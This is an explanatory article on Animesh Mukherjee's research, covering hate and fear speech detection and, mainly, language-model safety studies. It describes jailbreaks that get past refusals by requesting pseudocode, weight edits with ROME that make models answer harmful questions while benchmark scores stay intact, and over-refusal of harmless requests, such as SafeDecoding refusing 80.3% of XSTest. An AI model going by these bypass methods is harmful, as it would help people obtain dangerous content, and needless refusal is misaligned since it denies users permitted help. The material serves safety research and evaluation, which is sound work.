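# Animesh Mukherjee's research on harmful outputs and safety alignment in language models

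## Who is Animesh Mukherjee, and how did he come to study language-model safety?

Animesh Mukherjee is a computer scientist and full professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur, in West Bengal. His research group studies why large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give harmful answers and how to prevent them. His earlier research was on a different subject. He wrote his doctoral thesis, also at Kharagpur, on how inventories of speech sounds organise themselves, or how languages settle on some sets of consonants and vowels and not others. He was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Complex Systems Lagrange Lab of the ISI Foundation in Italy.

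In an old profile on the IIT Kharagpur website, Mukherjee is mainly a network scientist who applies complex networks and agent-based simulation to language change, social media and information retrieval. On his homepage, he now calls his field "content governance", which covers the moderation of harmful content, the fairness of systems such as shopping sites and face recognition, and the upkeep of large shared works like Wikipedia. His research on language-model safety grew out of the moderation work.

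### The basic terms

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a long list of candidates with different probabilities. A model trained only on internet text has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to give acceptable answers and to refuse harmful requests with a reply such as "Sorry, I can't help with that." A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request so that a safety-trained model answers what it would normally refuse.

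Researchers usually report harmful outputs as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests that get a response judged unsafe. A lower ASR means a safer model. In most of this group's papers, the responses are labeled harmful or not by a model judge, which is another language model, usually GPT-4. Any mistakes the judge makes affect the ASR.

A low attack success rate (ASR) is weak evidence on its own that a defence works, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero and is useless. Models can also over-refuse, rejecting harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Hate speech detectors, which Mukherjee worked on earlier, can likewise err in both directions, by missing real hate or flagging an innocent post.

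### Hate speech, fear speech and faces

Many early hate-speech detectors flagged innocent posts because they relied on particular words, so a post that merely named a frequently attacked group could be labelled toxic. In *HateXplain*, a dataset paper with Mukherjee as last author, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) tried to teach detectors which words made a post hateful. They took 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the group it targeted. For the hateful and offensive posts, workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. The researchers then trained models with two penalties, one for a wrong label and one for attention that differed from the workers' averaged highlights.

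Training on the human highlights barely changed accuracy. BERT, the strongest model in the test, went from 69.0% to 69.8%. The training reduced bias more. On a measure of how well a model separates toxic from normal posts that mention the same community, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, BERT rose from 0.762 to 0.807. Oddly, the overlap between BERT's attention and the human highlights fell from 0.497 to 0.411 after this training, on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

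The HateXplain labels are not very reliable. All three workers chose different labels for 919 posts, which Mathew and colleagues dropped. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a later check of the 1,922 test posts. A new model had contradicted the HateXplain label on 597 of them, and two researchers re-read those posts. They judged 335 problematic, about 17% of the whole test set, though they did not check the posts where the model agreed with the label. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still uses the dataset as its benchmark.

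Fear speech is harder to detect than posts full of slurs. It tries to make readers afraid of a group, often through what looks like an argument, such as one that portrays migrants as an invading army and cites statistics. *On the rise of fear speech in online social media*, a 2023 study in the journal PNAS by Saha, Garimella and colleagues, with Mukherjee again as last author, found that a standard toxicity scorer barely distinguished fear speech from normal posts. Fear speech averaged 0.51 on the scorer's scale, compared with 0.47 for normal posts and 0.69 for hate speech.

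To measure how widely such posts spread, the researchers and their crowd workers labelled about 10,000 Gab posts by hand. The researchers trained a classifier on these posts, ran it over a much larger collection, and kept only the labels it assigned with high confidence, which gave them about 400,000 fear speech posts and 700,000 hate speech posts. The heaviest posters of fear speech had more followers than the heaviest posters of hate speech and were closer to the centre of the network. The researchers also studied 179 active users who posted neither kind but followed people who did. Fear speech made up 1.5% of the posts that reached these users and hate speech 2%, but they reposted fear speech about four times as often.

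In a separate survey, judges saw pairs of posts and chose the one they believed more. They chose fear speech in 69 of 100 pairs. This test slightly favors the thesis, since a string of insults makes no claim that anyone could believe. The classifier's errors are a bigger concern. In spot checks, just over 70% of its confident labels were correct, so more than a quarter of the posts could be misclassified. The reposting gap is large enough that it may well hold despite these errors, but the exact ratios are less reliable than the direction. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026), a review of fear speech research, still cites the study for the reach of such posts.

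Mukherjee's fairness research examines who bears a system's errors. For *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, with Mukherjee as last author, collected photographs of 6,579 professional cricketers from eight countries. They tested how well five face-recognition systems, three commercial and two open-source, predicted whether each player was a man or a woman. Cricket was a good choice because one sports website listed players' names, countries and sexes for both rich and poor countries (the researchers counted South Africa among the rich ones).

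| System | Women, Global North | Women, Global South | Men, Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 96.26% | 88.35% | 98.93% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 95.37% | 82.11% | 98.81% |
| Face++ | 89.68% | 61.25% | 99.76% |
| Deepface (open-source) | 75.98% | 26.29% | 99.91% |
| Libfaceid (open-source) | 30.25% | 15.18% | 98.53% |

These accuracies are for the unaltered photographs. Only 369 of the pictures show women from the Global South, but the gap runs in the same direction in all five systems, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Jaiswal and colleagues then retrained Deepface on just 16 pictures, one man and one woman from each country. On a held-out test, its accuracy rose from 30% to 88.75% for women from the Global South but fell from 100% to about 86% for men from the Global North. Part of the retraining's effect was therefore to move errors from one group to another.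 Safety defences run the same risk when they reduce harmful answers but make a model refuse more harmless requests.

### From sorting posts to steering text

The studies so far sort or score existing content, but counterspeech, a direct reply that tries to undermine a hateful post, has to be written. Volunteers who write it all day find the work draining. In *CounterGeDi*, Saha, Singh and colleagues (2022) built a system that drafts replies for these volunteers and lets them set the tone. Mukherjee is again the last author. The technique matters for later work.

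One model, DialoGPT, learns to write replies from pairs of hateful posts and human answers. A second, smaller model acts as the controller. It has learned to estimate how probable a piece of text would be as polite writing and how probable as impolite writing. If the text is nine times as probable under "polite", the controller gives it a politeness score of 0.9. DialoGPT writes the first ten tokens alone. After that, the system combines the two models at every step:

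$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto P_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \times P_\theta(c \mid x_t, x_{<t})^{\omega}$$

Here $x_t$ is a candidate for the next token and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. $P_{LM}$ is the reply model's probability for the candidate, $P_\theta$ is the controller's score for the desired quality $c$, and $\omega$ sets how much weight the controller gets. Suppose DialoGPT gives "idiotic" a probability of 0.3 and "mistaken" 0.1, while the controller scores them 0.1 and 0.9 for politeness. With $\omega = 1$ the products are 0.03 and 0.09, so "mistaken" becomes three times as likely as "idiotic" without any change to DialoGPT itself. To control several qualities at once, the system multiplies in several controllers, each with its own weight.

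On three datasets politeness rose by roughly 15% to 19%, for instance from 5.14 to 6.11 on a seven-point scale, and the replies stayed about as close to the human-written ones as before. Fluency fell slightly. These scores came from automatic classifiers, and a small human check did not always agree with them. On one dataset the classifier's joy score nearly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.34, while human annotators' joy ratings on 20 examples fell from 2.5 to 1.0 out of 5. Twenty examples prove little, but the disagreement is a reason for caution about relying on model judges. Saha and colleagues measured the tone of the replies, not whether they changed anyone's mind, and advised against running such a system without people in charge.

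SafeInfer, the group's later defence for language models, is also a decoding-time method, meaning that it acts while the model is choosing each next word.

By 2023 general-purpose chatbots could also detect hate speech. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), Das, Pandey and Mukherjee gave gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, a definition of hate speech and asked it to judge, yes or no, whether test sentences in 11 languages were hateful. Its macro F1 score, which here averages performance on hateful and harmless sentences, was 89.2 out of 100 in English, 71.6 in Arabic and 67.3 in Hindi.

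The model's main problem was flagging harmless text as hateful. In Hindi it scored 96.3 on hateful sentences and 38.3 on harmless ones. It did especially badly on counterspeech, getting 4.1% right on one set of Hindi sentences that denounce hate and 1.4% on a similar Arabic set. The model is long obsolete, and its scores are now only of historical interest. The error is the same as over-refusal, since in both cases a model treats harmless text as harmful because it looks similar. In a companion study, *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection* (2023), Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues varied the prompts and tried adding explanations, context and information about the victims.

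With *MemeSense* (Adak, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), on which Mukherjee is last author, the group moved from questioning language models to altering them. The researchers wanted a model that explains why nobody should post a given meme, even when the picture contains no text. A first model identifies the kind of harm, such as body shaming or vulgarity, and the system then finds similar memes with explanations. Showing these examples to a model every time is slow, so the researchers trained "cognitive shift vectors", one for each layer of the model, which they add to its internal activations. They trained the vectors to make the model's output without examples resemble the original model's output with them. This is a form of steering, which means changing a model's activations or selected weights to push its behaviour in a chosen direction without full retraining.

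On the group's own 484 memes, the system's explanations were much closer to the reference answers than those of the best rival method (a similarity of 0.78 against 0.55 for memes with text, and 0.71 against 0.51 for those without). But GPT-4o had drafted those reference answers. On an outside collection, where crowd workers wrote the answers, the lead shrank to 0.31 against 0.24, which is probably the fairer comparison. Both collections consist of harmful memes, so the results don't show how often the system would treat a harmless meme as harmful.

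### What he has said and taught about safety

In *Safety Alignment of LLMs*, a short talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published in April 2025, Mukherjee (2025) began with jailbreaks. He said that most models recognise a harmful request in ordinary prose, yet many comply when the user asks for the same thing as code or pseudocode, as the group's TechHazardQA study found. He then presented SafeInfer as a way to turn a model's "Sure" into "Sorry", and discussed work on harmful answers across cultures and languages. He credited his students and collaborators at Microsoft in India. He supported the defences with attack success rates but gave no figures for over-refusal.

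By December 2025 that gap had closed, at least in teaching. In *Beyond Guardrails*, a half-day tutorial at a computational linguistics conference, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2025) listed "overkill (helpfulness loss)" among the things a safety test should measure. Their open problems included harmful requests disguised as innocent arithmetic, and AI agents whose tools can turn a harmless request into a risky action. They also argued that a single global safety policy either blocks too much or harms particular groups. Mukherjee's biography for the tutorial gives his main interest as safe and responsible AI and no longer mentions content governance. His funding has also shifted toward safety. IIT Kharagpur lists him as principal investigator on a Microsoft project on safety alignment and a publicly funded Indian project on attacks that exploit a model's reasoning.

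His two fellow presenters are also his most frequent co-authors on safety. Somnath Banerjee submitted his doctoral thesis at Kharagpur in May 2025 and now works at Cisco. Rima Hazra took her doctorate there and is a postdoctoral researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology. Sayan Layek, one of Mukherjee's doctoral students, is the third frequent co-author. The three also publish without Mukherjee, which causes confusion. For example, the tutorial's list of its instructors' recent work includes "Safety Arithmetic" and "Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind", but Mukherjee is not an author of either. The following sections therefore state who wrote each paper.

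In spring 2026 Mukherjee taught a course on AI safety with Pawan Goyal, a co-author of HateXplain. The syllabus (IIT Kharagpur, 2026) covers the group's own research areas, including types of jailbreak, model editing and decoding-time alignment. It also covers scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work too difficult for people to check directly, and superalignment, the problem of aligning systems more capable than people. The course description includes norms and policies in AI safety, alongside technical work. A web search found no public statement by Mukherjee on extinction risk from AI, on how soon advanced AI will arrive or on AI regulation.

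## Does a model stay safe when it answers in code or when its weights are edited?

Mukherjee says many models refuse a harmful request in prose yet comply when the user wants a program. This point comes from TechHazardQA, a dataset that Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?*, with Mukherjee as last author. They posted the paper in February 2024 and published it in June 2025 at ICWSM, a conference on the web and social media. The group calls an answer "instruction-centric" when it is pseudocode (a loose sketch of a program that people can read but a computer can't run), a program or a software snippet instead of ordinary text. The paper also tests whether a small change to a model's weights makes harmful answers more common.

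### One question, two kinds of answer

To build the dataset, the researchers had Mistral 7B, a small open model with little safety training, write questions in seven areas: biotechnology, nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, finance, social media, and public health. They removed the harmless questions by hand, which left about 7,745. They then put each question to four open models, once for a text answer and once for pseudocode. The models were Meta's Llama-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B itself, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4 judged the responses, and three engineering students checked a random 30% of them, agreeing with GPT-4 in 97.5% of cases.

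In biotechnology, GPT-4 marked 48.7% of Llama-2 13B's pseudocode answers as harmful, compared with 10.5% of its text answers. Averaging the paper's results over all seven areas gives a less uniform picture:

| Model | Harmful text | Harmful pseudocode | Harmful pseudocode, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 24.1% | 82.6% | 86.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 9.7% | 47.1% | 65.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 63.2% | 84.7% |
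| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.0% | 69.5% | 89.6% |

Banerjee and colleagues write that pseudocode increased unethical responses by about 2% to 38% across the models, but the averages do not fit that range. Compared with text, pseudocode raised the average rate by 59 percentage points for Llama-2 7B and 37 for Llama-2 13B, but lowered it by 3 for Mistral and 17 for Mixtral. The researchers note the decrease for Mixtral. For Mistral, however, they write that pseudocode was far more harmful in every area except finance and public health. Their table shows that text was more harmful in four of the seven areas, and where pseudocode was more harmful, the difference was at most 6.4 points.

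A likely reason is that Llama-2 had extensive safety training and so had refusals that could be lost, while the other two models already answered most of these questions in plain text. The paper's link for Mixtral leads to the base model, which has no chat training. But differences in safety training can't be the whole explanation. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, all four models, including Mixtral, gave harmful pseudocode 89% to 96% of the time and harmful text only 22% to 29% of the time.

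Prompts that also told the model to produce the code step by step made all four models less safe, as the last column of the table shows. Developers often use such prompts to improve a model's reasoning. Showing the models a sample answer first lowered the pseudocode figure for Llama-2 7B, to 75%, and raised it for the other three. The step-by-step result did not hold for every model when Banerjee, Layek and colleagues repeated the test for *SafeInfer* (2025), the paper on the group's later defence. Llama-2 7B's figure again rose slightly, from 86.9% to 89.1%, but Mistral's fell from 57.6% to 41.4%.

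The text prompt only requested an answer, while the pseudocode prompt turned the question into a programming task and supplied an outline for the program. Some of Llama-2's extra compliance may therefore be due to the outline rather than the format.

### Would the code help anyone do harm?

GPT-4 classified each response as meeting ethical standards or raising ethical concerns. Much text that raises ethical concerns would not help a criminal. In one of the paper's examples, on genetic engineering, the main step of the program adds a mutation rate to a variable called "dna" and returns the sum, which would accomplish nothing in a laboratory. Another example calls a series of functions that the answer never defines. A refusal would have been better in both cases, but neither program gives a wrongdoer much beyond what was already in the question.

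The students' agreement with GPT-4 shows that the judge applied its standard much as people would, but not that the standard measures danger. The researchers also scored the responses with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer, and treated a lower reward as greater harm. Pseudocode responses scored worse almost everywhere. But answers that are vague or miss the point can also get low rewards, because people dislike those too. TechHazardQA is therefore good evidence that a request for code could get past Llama-2's refusals, but weak evidence that the results were dangerous.

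### How model editing works

Model editing means changing a few of a model's weights directly to alter what it says about one subject. People ordinarily use it to correct facts without expensive retraining. For example, if a model still named Rishi Sunak as prime minister after the 2024 British election, its owner could edit it to name Keir Starmer. All the studies here use ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which other researchers published in 2022. ROME treats one layer of the network as a kind of lookup table, in which an incoming pattern of activity, the key, retrieves an outgoing pattern, the value.

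1. The editor supplies a prompt ("The prime minister of the UK is"), its subject ("the UK") and the new answer ("Keir Starmer").
2. ROME runs the prompt through the model and records the key $k$ that reaches the chosen layer at the last token of the subject.
3. It searches for a value $v^*$ that would make the model give the new answer if the layer produced it.
4. It changes the layer's weight matrix $W$ just enough that $k$ now retrieves $v^*$, and leaves every other layer alone.

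The change in the last step is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that the layer usually receives. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ cancels the fraction and leaves exactly $v^*$. Any other key $k_2$ moves the output in the same direction, in proportion to its overlap with $k$, which is $(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k_2$ divided by $(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k$. If the overlap is zero, nothing changes. If it is one half, the output moves by half as much. An edit about one subject can therefore affect related ones.

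### What rose from 18.9% to 56.7%?

For the editing experiment, Banerjee and colleagues altered the fifth layer of both Llama-2 models and of Mistral. Each edit consisted of an unethical question, its subject and an unethical answer, all written by the unsafe model that had produced the dataset. The experiment therefore tests deliberate tampering and provides little evidence about the effects of factual updates, such as changing the name of a prime minister.

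According to the abstract, a single edit raised the tendency to produce unethical content in pseudocode "in comparison to text responses" from 18.9% to 56.7% when the prompt contained no examples and no step-by-step instruction. Each figure is the share of pseudocode answers that were harmful minus the share of text answers that were harmful, in percentage points. The paper's discussion section mistakenly presents them as rates of harmful pseudocode.

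The comparison also mixes models. The 18.9 is the average gap for all four unedited models, including the two for which text was worse. The 56.7 matches the edited Llama-2 7B, whose own gap had been 58.5 before the edit. For that model the gap shrank slightly. Banerjee (2025) repeats the original figures without correction in a doctoral thesis that Mukherjee supervised, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*. A fairer comparison sets each model beside itself, again averaged over the seven areas:

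| Model | Harmful text, before and after | Harmful pseudocode, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 24.1% → 29.1% | 82.6% → 85.8% | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 9.7% → 30.4% | 47.1% → 87.1% | 37.4 → 56.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0% → 32.4% | 63.2% → 89.5% | −2.8 → 57.1 |

Harmful pseudocode became more common in all three models, and much more common in two of them. But Mistral's text answers became twice as safe, and it is hard to see why inserting a harmful answer would do that. The three models also started far apart yet ended within four points of one another on every measure, which is odd. Something besides the edit may have differed between the two rounds of testing. The increase in harmful pseudocode is plausible, but its size in each model would need to be measured again under identical conditions.

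Editing the weights barely changed Llama-2 7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The unedited model scored 45.2%, and the two edited versions that the researchers tested scored 44.7% and 44.9%. This matters for security because someone who downloaded a tampered model and ran the usual tests would probably not notice the tampering.

### The earlier study, without Mukherjee

The idea for the experiment came from *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (2024), by Hazra, Layek, Somnath Banerjee and Soujanya Poria. Its abstract describes a paradox in which injecting accurate information, though crucial for reliability, can make a model unsafe. The edits were again unethical answers from an unsafe model, rather than routine updates. The researchers kept an answer only if ChatGPT raised ethical concerns about it. "Accurate" here seems to mean that the answer addressed the question, since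 the researchers describe no separate check of whether it was true.

Their dataset, NicheHazardQA, has about 500 unethical questions, and the main tests used six of its topics, including hate speech, fake news and weapons. They edited Llama-2 7B with one question and answer from a topic, then asked it the remaining questions on that topic and a sample from the others. Averaged over the six topics, the share of unethical responses rose from 28.5% to 58.7% on the same topic, but only from 31.4% to 33.8% on other topics. The largest same-topic increase was for conspiracy theories, from 19.5% to 67.3%.

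This is the clearest editing result in the group's work, because the same model answers both sets of questions and the damage appears mainly where the edit was made. It is less clear that other models behave the same way. With Mistral, the average on the same topic rose only from 30.0% to 32.8%, and on fake news it fell from 47.2% to 23.5%. With Google's Gemma 7B, it rose from 16.2% to 24.2%, while the weapons figure fell from 37.3% to 8.5%. The main experiments also don't test an edit that inserts a harmless fact about the same subject, so it is impossible to tell how much of the damage came from the unethical answer and how much from changing the weights at all.

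### When an edited model looks safer

Banerjee and colleagues tested an edited Llama-2 7B for the SafeInfer paper, this time on six collections of harmful questions in plain text. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is safer.

| Question set | Unedited Llama-2 | Edited Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| AdvBench | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 24.5% |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6% | 43.6% |
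| TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 45.9% |
| HarmEval | 12.7% | 18.2% |

The edited model was safer on three sets and less safe on three. The rise on HarmEval, the group's own set, is doubtful because elsewhere the same paper gives the unedited model's score as 21.6%, and against that baseline the edit made the model slightly safer. The rise on TechHazardQA is under three points, and about two for pseudocode prompts, from 86.2% to 88.3%. Only the rise on NicheHazardQA is substantial. If the edits came from that dataset, this fits the earlier finding that the damage stays near the topic of the edit.

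The unedited scores are unstable too. Llama-2 7B gave harmful text answers to 24% of TechHazardQA questions in the first paper and 43% in this one. The second test used a smaller sample and asked the questions more directly, without the first paper's instruction to print only the answer. The 19-point difference is still larger than any of the three rises in the table. These results don't support a general claim that editing makes a model unsafe.

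Ordinary factual edits, by contrast, often fail to carry over to other languages or to rewordings of the question. In *Breaking Boundaries* (2024), a study that appeared at a conference in 2025 and whose last author is Mukherjee, Banerjee, Halder and colleagues edited facts in models covering eight languages. When they edited a fact in German with ROME and asked about it in the same language, two European-language models gave the new answer 83% of the time. When they made the edit in English and asked in German, the figure was about 50%. Edits in English had almost no effect on answers in Tamil and Kannada. Even when both the edit and the question were in German, the models gave the new answer to a reworded question only about 27% of the time.

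That makes it more striking that one unethical answer could affect Llama-2's answers on a whole topic. Perhaps a willingness to answer spread, rather than the content of the answer. Banerjee and colleagues did not test safety, so this is a guess.

### Do the problems persist in newer models?

The four models in these studies are long out of date, but later work has found the same two weaknesses in others. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of test sets for malicious code, reports results from its authors' own unpublished benchmark of thirteen coding models. The models refused nearly all requests for harmful information in prose, but their refusal rates for matching requests for working code were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower. The review recommends keeping the two kinds of request apart, since a combined refusal rate depends on how many of each the test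 contains.

It has also become easier to argue that the output is dangerous. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) points out that a coding model that complies with a single request may return a working program, such as one that locks a victim's files for ransom. It concludes that coding models should meet a stricter standard of refusal than chatbots. This argument applies much more to finished software than to the pseudocode in TechHazardQA. Good behaviour in chat also does not guarantee that a coding agent will stay safe over a longer software project.

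Llama-2 appeared safer in *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025), which gave 70 models 509 handwritten prompts about harmful programming tasks. Llama-2 13B had the fifth-lowest share of plainly harmful answers, and models built for coding did no better than general ones. Larger models gave somewhat fewer harmful answers, but the correlation was weak (−0.27). The study graded responses on four levels, from refusal to full compliance, so a harmless reply about a harmful subject could get credit. The contrast with TechHazardQA suggests that results depend heavily on how the request is worded and what the judge is asked, as well as on the code format.

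Tampering with weights remains a problem for any model that people can download. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used editing to insert misinformation and bias, and found that inserting a single biased sentence could make a model less fair overall. *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, a 2025 position paper, adds that anyone can upload an altered model to public sites without a check, and calls for models that resist tampering.

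*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) offers a clue about which part of a model's safety fails, though it studies fine-tuning (retraining a model on new examples) rather than ROME. After training on harmful examples, three coding models complied with most harmful requests. The researchers built simple classifiers that used the models' internal activations to distinguish 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones. In the later layers, the classifiers still scored above 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The models had kept the information that a request was harmful, but it no longer reliably led them to refuse.

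## Can a model be made safer while it is answering?

Safety training happens before anyone uses a model, and a request for code can sometimes get past it. SafeInfer is a defence that acts while the model is generating its answer. Banerjee and colleagues, including Mukherjee, posted the method in June 2024 and presented it in 2025 at AAAI, a large AI conference. First, a "safety vector" shifts the model's internal state towards refusing harmful requests. Then "guided decoding" lowers the probability of words that a copy of the model deliberately made harmful is more likely to use.

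### Hidden states, attention heads and function vectors

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2 7B. After each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for every token, which researchers call the hidden state. A layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Part of what it adds comes from attention heads, small components that carry information from one token to another. At the last token of a prompt,

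$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell j}$ is the contribution of head $j$, and $m_\ell$ is the contribution of the layer's other main component, which handles each token separately.

Suppose a prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, big:". The model works out from the examples that the task is to give opposites, and it answers "small". A few heads carry a compact representation of such a task, as Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They located those heads as follows:

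1. They recorded each head's average output over many prompts that showed a task correctly.
2. They ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which hide the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average.
3. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer, averaged over many tasks.
4. They added up the average outputs of the top heads (ten of them in GPT-J, an older open model). The sum is the function vector for that task.

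The researchers then gave GPT-J questions with no examples and added the function vector about a third of the way through its layers. Average accuracy on six simple tasks, such as naming opposites and capital cities, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the vector in late layers raised accuracy much less, probably because too few layers remain to carry out the task.

### The safety vector

Banerjee and colleagues apply the same recipe to refusal. They prepare about 100 prompts, each with ten harmful questions, safe answers to them, and a last question left open. One of the sample answers is simply "I do not answer this because it is harmful." They average the outputs of the influential heads over these prompts, sum the averages into a vector $SV$, and add it to the hidden state at layer 9:

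$$h' = h + \gamma \cdot SV$$

They tried strengths from 0 to 1.2 and settled on $\gamma = 0.5$, where both the attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal were lowest.

Following Todd and colleagues, the researchers chose the heads for their influence on ordinary tasks rather than for any role in safety. Although the paper's title calls the method "context adaptive", the vector is the same for every request, and only guided decoding depends on what the user has asked.

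### Guided decoding

For guided decoding, the researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. When someone asks this copy for something harmful, it is more likely to begin with "Sure" than with "Sorry". Both models then read the user's request, and SafeInfer combines their probabilities for each next word:

$$C = \mathrm{softmax}(\max(\log M', \log M_{unsafe})), \qquad M_{safe} = M' - \lambda C$$

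$M'$ is the target model with the safety vector added, $M_{unsafe}$ is the harmful copy, and $\lambda$ is 0.99. The formula for $C$ looks forbidding, but it only takes the larger of the two probabilities for each word and rescales the results to add up to one. Here is an invented example with three possible first words:

| Word | Target | Harmful copy | $C$ | Subtracting probabilities | Subtracting logarithms |
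|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −0.09 | almost 0 |
| Sorry | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| I | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The larger values are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.10. Dividing them by their sum, 1.30, gives $C$. After the subtraction, "Sorry" outranks "Sure".

As printed, the equation subtracts probabilities and gives "Sure" a negative probability, so it can't be the complete method. The technique comes from Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), who in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* combine several models with formulas such as "child-like model minus 0.6 times adult-like model". Their symbols stand for logarithms of probabilities, and they rescale the result. SafeInfer probably works the same way, since Banerjee and colleagues say they follow this method and keep its default $\lambda$.

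In the logarithmic version, a word keeps its relative weight if the target gives it at least as much probability as the harmful copy does. Otherwise its weight becomes

$$M'(x) \times \left(\frac{M'(x)}{M_{unsafe}(x)}\right)^{\lambda/(1-\lambda)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$, the exponent is 99, so the method penalizes words much more harshly than "subtract" suggests. If the harmful copy gives a word a probability just 5% higher than the target does, the word loses more than 99% of its weight. "Sure" effectively disappears, while "Sorry" and "I" keep their three-to-one ratio.

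Such a harsh rule could damage ordinary text. When Dekoninck and colleagues used it to make replies less toxic, raising $\lambda$ from 0.96 to 0.99 made the text 9% to 23% less predictable to the original model, a common sign of lower fluency. For one of their three models, the increase did not reduce toxicity.

### What happened to the attack success rates

Banerjee and colleagues tested each part of SafeInfer alone and then both together. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs), and "as code" means the instruction-centric prompts from TechHazardQA.

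| Model and questions | No defence | Safety vector only | Guided decoding only | SafeInfer (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, AdvBench | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama-2, TechHazardQA in text | 43.0% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% |
| Llama-2, TechHazardQA as code | 86.9% | 87.7% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Mistral, AdvBench | 65.0% | 54.2% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Mistral, TechHazardQA in text | 72.4% | 70.4% | 50.6% | 48.3% |
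| Mistral, TechHazardQA as code | 57.6% | 57.9% | 47.9% | 46.3% |
| Edited Llama-2, TechHazardQA as code | 88.3% | 88.3% | 34.9% | 23.7% |

Guided decoding accounts for most of the reduction in harmful answers. The safety vector alone often changes little, and on one test set it raised Mistral's attack success rate from 35.1% to 46.4%. But for Llama-2's code answers, adding the vector to guided decoding cut the remaining harmful answers by about 40%. Perhaps the vector makes "Sorry" more likely, but still less likely than "Sure". It would then have no effect alone, but would help once guided decoding had removed "Sure".

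Mistral still gave harmful answers to almost half of the TechHazardQA questions. Guided decoding can remove a word but can't supply a refusal, so it should work best on a model that was already close to refusing, as Llama-2 was, unlike Mistral. But Vicuna and Falcon gave harmful text answers even more often than Mistral (80.9% and 84.2%), and their rates fell to 12.3% and 14.2%, so something else must also be involved.

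SafeInfer cut the edited Llama-2's attack success rate to zero on four of six sets of plain-text questions. Oddly, the unedited model did worse under the same defence, with rates between 1.1% and 3.6% on those four sets.

The best argument for SafeInfer is that it adds little to over-refusal. XSTest is a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama-2 refused 17.8% of them without the defence and 20.1% with it, and Mistral refused 5.2% either way. SafeDecoding, a rival method that raises the probability of words typical of a refusal, lowered Llama-2's ASR on AdvBench to 4.9%, nearly as low as SafeInfer did, but it made the model refuse 80.3% of the harmless questions. However, Banerjee and colleagues seem to have chosen $\gamma$ with the same XSTest questions they later used for the final score.

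SafeInfer also left general ability almost intact. Llama-2's score fell from 46.9% to 46.5% on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, and from 22.3% to 22.1% on school mathematics. But the paper reports no measure of fluency. This matters because GPT-4 judged only whether a response raised ethical concerns, so a garbled answer would usually pass.

### How far the tests can be trusted

The study used HarmEval, the group's own set of about 550 harmful questions, as the source of the safe demonstrations for the vector, as training data for the harmful copy, and as one of the six tests. The researchers do not describe keeping the test questions separate. Llama-2's fall on HarmEval from 21.6% to 1.1% is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to new requests. The falls on the other five sets were also large, so reusing HarmEval can't explain the whole result.

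HarmEval is also narrower than its eleven categories suggest. The researchers kept only questions that an automatic scorer rated at least 0.7 out of 1 for toxicity. A polite request for help with fraud would probably score too low to be included, much as the toxicity scorer missed fear speech in the group's earlier work.

The paper gives two conflicting scores for unprotected Llama-2 on HarmEval, 21.6% and 12.7%. The first has better support because the preprint's results for the eleven categories average 21.6%.

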